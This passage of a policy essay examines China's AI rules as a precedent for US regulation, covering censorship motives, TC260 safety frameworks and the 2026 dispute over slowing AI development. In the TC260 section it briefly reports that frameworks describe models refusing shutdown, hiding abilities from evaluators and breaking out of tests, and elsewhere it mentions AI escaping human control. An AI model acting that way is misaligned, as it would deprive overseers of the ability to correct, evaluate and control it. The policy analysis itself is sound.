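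Abiri also doubts that regulation slows innovation, and argues that environmental standards helped to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Much of the research Abiri relies on is about environmental rules, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness. That is a reason to expect small effects from AI rules too, but a delay of a few months matters more in AI than in most of the industries those studies covered.

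### Who cites China's example

Where Sheehan is cited by name, his influence is clearest on other policy analysts. The 2023 Brookings commentary quotes his *Foreign Policy* article from that year, which said that Western governments "can actually learn a lot" from the way China governs AI. The commentary also uses his Carnegie research to identify the Chinese institutions that shape AI policy. It aims to persuade Western officials to talk to Chinese regulators about choices such as licensing. It tentatively suggests that licensing may not hold back innovation, since three of the first five companies that the CAC approved were startups, though five approvals were too few to settle the matter.

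In *The Cafeteria Approach*, a blogger at *The Glittering Eye* criticized the same *Foreign Policy* article, calling it naive to pick features from another country's system as if from a menu when Chinese society is so different. Sheehan partly addresses this complaint in his 2026 commentary, where he says Washington shouldn't just imitate Beijing.

Journalists quote the Carnegie researchers too. In early 2026, The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* cited Singer on how much OpenAI's legal duties for testing models before release differ from Alibaba's. But the article also called China's rules "another layer of constraint" on companies already short of chips, which is closer to the view that regulation slows AI than to Sheehan's view.

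No US legislator appears to have cited Sheehan by name in arguing for AI rules, although a hearing record could contain a passing reference. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, has come closest to making Sheehan's argument. In a 2025 essay, published the year before Sheehan's commentary, Murphy called the industry's warnings about losing to China a "fraud", according to Axios. In a passage quoted in a release from his office, he wrote that China had built some of the world's earliest AI regulations and still produced DeepSeek, which showed that regulation and innovation "can, and do, co-exist". The release does not mention Sheehan or Carnegie. Murphy also said that China was actively working toward a national AI law, but by Singer and Sheehan's account the government had put that law off.

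Carnegie has a more direct connection to California through its president, who co-led the state's 2025 report on frontier AI policy, and Singer, who helped write it. Their involvement doesn't show that China's example influenced the report's recommendations.

Graylin and Rosenwasser made the same case in *Lawfare* four weeks after Sheehan's commentary, without citing Carnegie. They write that Beijing has shown that "pre-deployment review can coexist with a fast-moving industry", but they accept that heavy-handed rules can entrench incumbents, and they see Europe as a warning. They also point out, as Sheehan does not, that when Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying it to build demand for Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better. A government that put having the best models above everything else would have let them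 buy it. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further than Sheehan by suggesting that China has already matched any caution the United States might show. Critics who regard the Chinese rules as censorship would dispute that.

Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* makes the related argument that the United States should compete with China at regulating AI as well as at building it. Dorsey's article for Heritage doesn't use China's rules in its argument. It says that China won't win "because they have less AI oversight", which seems to accept that China has less. It still calls for federal standards before Congress overrides state laws.

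## Whether China's rules serve information control or safety

Some critics accept that China regulates AI but say its rules chiefly protect the Communist Party's control over what people can publish, read and ask. They conclude that the rules are no precedent for American safety rules and no sign that China would reciprocate if the United States restrained its own companies.

The claim about the party's motive is largely right, and Sheehan made it himself in 2023, but its implications are less clear. How the Chinese rules work determines whether Americans can learn anything from them. Whether China would match American restraint depends on what its leaders fear now, which may have little to do with why officials wrote a chatbot regulation three years ago.

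### What the test questions are about

Alex Colville presented evidence about China's motives in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), responding to Western researchers, including Sheehan and Singer, who thought Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. Singer had cited an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 as evidence of "a surprising consensus" with American developers about safeguards. Colville replied that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the national standard for testing chatbots, and he considered that standard a better guide to what the companies meant by safety.

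The standard's list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", the party's official moral code. These include undermining national unity, promoting terrorism and endangering national security. Many governments would worry about these risks, but a set of sample questions gives them an unusual meaning. A key body in drafting the standard helped write the questions, which went on sale in 2024 as a supplement. They test whether a model identifies advocating for human rights as a possible threat to state power, and the democratization of Taiwan as undermining national unity. They also treat academic research and public art as possible forms of extremism. The sample questions are not law, but they are good evidence of what the drafters meant.

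Colville also tried three Chinese models: GLM-4.5 from Zhipu, Qwen3 from Alibaba and R1 from DeepSeek. He asked each, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programs and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's named some, but also promoted government-sponsored ones. When Colville gave Zhipu's model a sample question about Taiwan, it replied that no "democratization process" existed there.

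China Media Project reports no repeated trials and no comparison with an American model. Its test shows that models from companies active in international safety talks can repeat the party's line, and that Chinese models differ in how far they do so. It can't show how often this happens or whether the testing standard caused it. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, and the company's own app might have given different answers. He didn't ask about weapons or loss of control, so the answers don't show whether the companies also test for those dangers.

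Carnegie's researchers would dispute little of this. In his 2023 paper, Sheehan called information control the overriding goal of China's AI rules, though he also listed reducing social harms and making China a leader in AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer described control of politically sensitive content as the "core driver" of the binding rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as supplementary concerns. They differ from Colville mainly over whether the party has since begun to worry about other dangers.

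### Whether a censor's rules can be a precedent

The motive behind the rules is irrelevant to the argument from China's catch-up. A company that must test its chatbot and wait for an official to accept the results faces much the same burden whether the test questions are about Taiwan or nerve gas.

The motive matters much more to anyone citing China as proof that testing makes AI safer. Checking that a chatbot deflects political questions is different from checking whether it can help design a pathogen or evade its operators. Sheehan and Singer wrote that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. China's experience therefore provides very little evidence about whether the tests would catch a dangerous model, though it provides a good deal about whether an industry can survive compulsory testing.

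The R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer works, argued in 2026 that censorship handicaps China. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the officials who succeeded in softening the CAC's first draft of its chatbot rules had the same worry. Entrepreneurs at a Shanghai conference that July had given him the impression that the CAC was still constantly testing models and changing its mind every day or week about what content was unacceptable.

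An opponent of regulation can argue that America should not give up this advantage by adding burdens of its own. But an American rule about cyberattacks or biological weapons could cost companies much less than China's rules do, because they would not have to keep up with the party's changing sensitivities.

A stronger reason not to treat China as a model is that its officials have so much discretion that companies have to guess which violations they will punish. In the same interview, Sheehan said that officials write many requirements and enforce them selectively. He expected the CAC to punish a platform that let a misleading, unlabeled video go viral, and perhaps to ignore influencers who use AI copies of themselves to save time.

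Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says the United States shouldn't copy China's approach, much of which conflicts with American values on free speech and the state's power over private companies. He recommends learning from China's system of registration, testing and technical standards. Chinese regulators first used these tools to control information, and have since applied them to companion chatbots, the labeling of AI content and, increasingly, AI agents.

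The companion rules are the best evidence that China's regulatory system can serve purposes other than information control. They protect minors and users in danger, which does little to help the party control information. The labels are more ambiguous evidence because they both protect people from fraud and help censors.

### What *anquan* means

Much of the dispute is over the meaning of *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security. A text about "AI *anquan*" may refer to a model that escapes human control, a hacked server or a forbidden opinion. Sheehan told Colville that in the past the party had mostly used the word about AI to mean ideology, political stability and content. By 2024 he thought some uses had moved closer to the Western sense.

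Sheehan's main evidence was a clause in the decision of the Third Plenum, a July 2024 meeting of party leaders that set economic and social policy for the next five years. The official English version calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) inferred the clause's meaning from its place in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety. A separate section of the decision mentions content produced by generative AI. Sheehan concluded that the clause referred to large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics.

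The clause's placement is good evidence that it isn't about censorship, but doesn't show which dangers the leaders had in mind. The clause comes immediately after one on cybersecurity, which could suggest a narrower meaning. Official commentary differed. An explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an op-ed in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan himself called the picture mixed.

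Sheehan found clearer concern among scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, the only scientist to have led the party's Politburo in a study session on AI, co-wrote a paper about systems that improve themselves until they far surpass human abilities. It predicted catastrophe unless researchers developed adequate countermeasures. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, signed a 2023 paper that named human extinction as a possible result of unchecked AI. Sheehan notes that senior academics often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States.

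In 2024 he suggested watching for a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up. One, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared the following year. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called this a pivotal moment, though they expected the association to face substantial obstacles at home.

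### From guidance to duties

The standards committee TC260 has addressed frontier safety risks in the most detail. In September 2025 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers nearly thirty risks. One is that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 proposed that developers exclude sensitive material on such weapons from training data, and that AI systems have emergency controls for extreme situations.

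Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience, which makes it less likely to be mere diplomacy. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and it had followed the first version within four months with a draft plan for technical standards. The framework also seems partly aimed at foreigners, since TC260 published an English translation and said the first version was meant to carry out China's international AI initiative.

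Version 3.0 came out on September 14, 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators, or break out of a test into outside systems. It also raises the possibility that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can control. Yet it makes promoting innovation the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips as a security risk, so *anquan* covers American trade policy as well as rogue models.

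These texts differ greatly in what they oblige a company to do:

| Text | Force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | What chatbots tell the public |
| AI companion rules, 2026 | Binding | Emotional dependence, minors and users in danger |
| Third Plenum decision, 2024 | Party plan | Oversight of AI safety, without details |
| Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0, 2025 and 2026 | Guidance | Many risks, including weapons and loss of control |
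| Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | Statement of principle | Keeping AI safe and controllable |

The risks that most worry American safety advocates appear in the guidance and speeches, while the binding rules deal mainly with content and harm to users. Ideas do move between these levels. In July 2026 Xi called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to a Xinhua commentary, and TC260 put nearly the same words into its framework two months later. But repeating the words does not by itself create a duty. A Chinese standards body's guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*.

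Sheehan and Singer expect guidance to become standards and regulation much faster in China than in the United States. Guidance on labeling did become regulation quickly, but labeling fits the CAC's usual work of policing content. Guidance on testing for biological weapons or loss of control would be harder to turn into regulation as quickly.

### Whether China would reciprocate

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears that America must slow down before it builds AI that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many people who defend American strategy this way first tell him they are not China experts.

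The party's interest in censorship is weak evidence that China won't act on AI safety, because a government that wants to control everything has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody controls. As Sheehan and Singer write, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's. But they also find that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. Confidence in the state may partly explain this. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible.

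In July 2026, after Trump and Xi had agreed at a summit in Beijing to begin a government dialogue on AI, Sheehan argued for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks because its own security required it, whatever the other did. Their officials and scientists would warn each other of new threats and share methods for detecting dangerous AI abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control.

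Some of that knowledge could also help a rival build stronger models. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, because Americans should want even an adversary to use it. If direct technical exchanges were too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing.

Sheehan doesn't ask either government to trust the other. Chinese officials may say they take a risk seriously without meaning it, but he thinks a detailed conversation often reveals whether they have done real work on it. He also rules out trading American chip exports for Chinese promises on safety, because a government that made such promises only as a concession wouldn't keep up its work on safety. If such a trade was all Chinese officials wanted, he would have the United States walk away.

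The proposal avoids the problem of enforcing a treaty, but it works only if each country sees enough danger to act alone. It offers little to someone who believes that safety requires both countries to slow down, because neither has much reason to slow down alone. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

Dario Amodei made that harder request of Beijing on September 12, 2026, in "We Must Pace the Frontier". Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, quotes his call to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards among democracies and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs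 of someone else's.

The foreign ministry responded on September 14, the day TC260's framework came out. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). The *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script". But it also published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), which argued that winning the AI race would not protect any country from AI's risks.

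Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, point out that most of the official attacks concerned how Amodei talked about China and barely dealt with pacing. His plan was to hold back Chinese companies and use the resulting lead to build a global safety regime, which state media saw as an attempt to exclude China. Sheehan and Zhuang think that when someone combines a technology proposal with an attack on the party, the party will always answer the attack. That seems reasonable, but it also means the official response is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a proposal without the export controls.

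Beyond the official statements, Sheehan and Zhuang found much more skepticism than outright rejection. Many Chinese commentators questioned the motives of the Americans calling for a slowdown, and others doubted it was feasible. In conversations, some influential members of the policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one possible response. But Sheehan and Zhuang say the wider community "is in no way embracing pacing".

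Their published sources can show which arguments circulate in China, and that people can openly discuss a slowdown there. The conversations show that some influential people are interested, but not how many. People who talk to an American think tank may be unusually open to cooperation, or may adjust what they say for a foreign listener. None of this shows what Xi would decide. Sheehan told Colville in 2024 that "we don't really know" how well the party's leaders understood AI.

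A few days before Sheehan and Zhuang published their findings, the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and might threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The article does not call for a slowdown. A follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website proposes remedies including human control and firm red lines, but also room for industry to experiment. The follow-up recommends that countries begin cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

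At a September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). After another meeting with Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". The Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes.

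In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) expect that Beijing's position could change if Chinese companies began to see catastrophic risks in their own models. For now, even scientists who have warned of catastrophe may oppose restraint. In *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, Faisal (2026) reports that Gao Wen, the co-author of the 2021 paper, told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "Development is paramount." Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. In 2024 he had described human-level AI as a distant possibility, which would explain how he can take the danger seriously yet see no reason to slow down.
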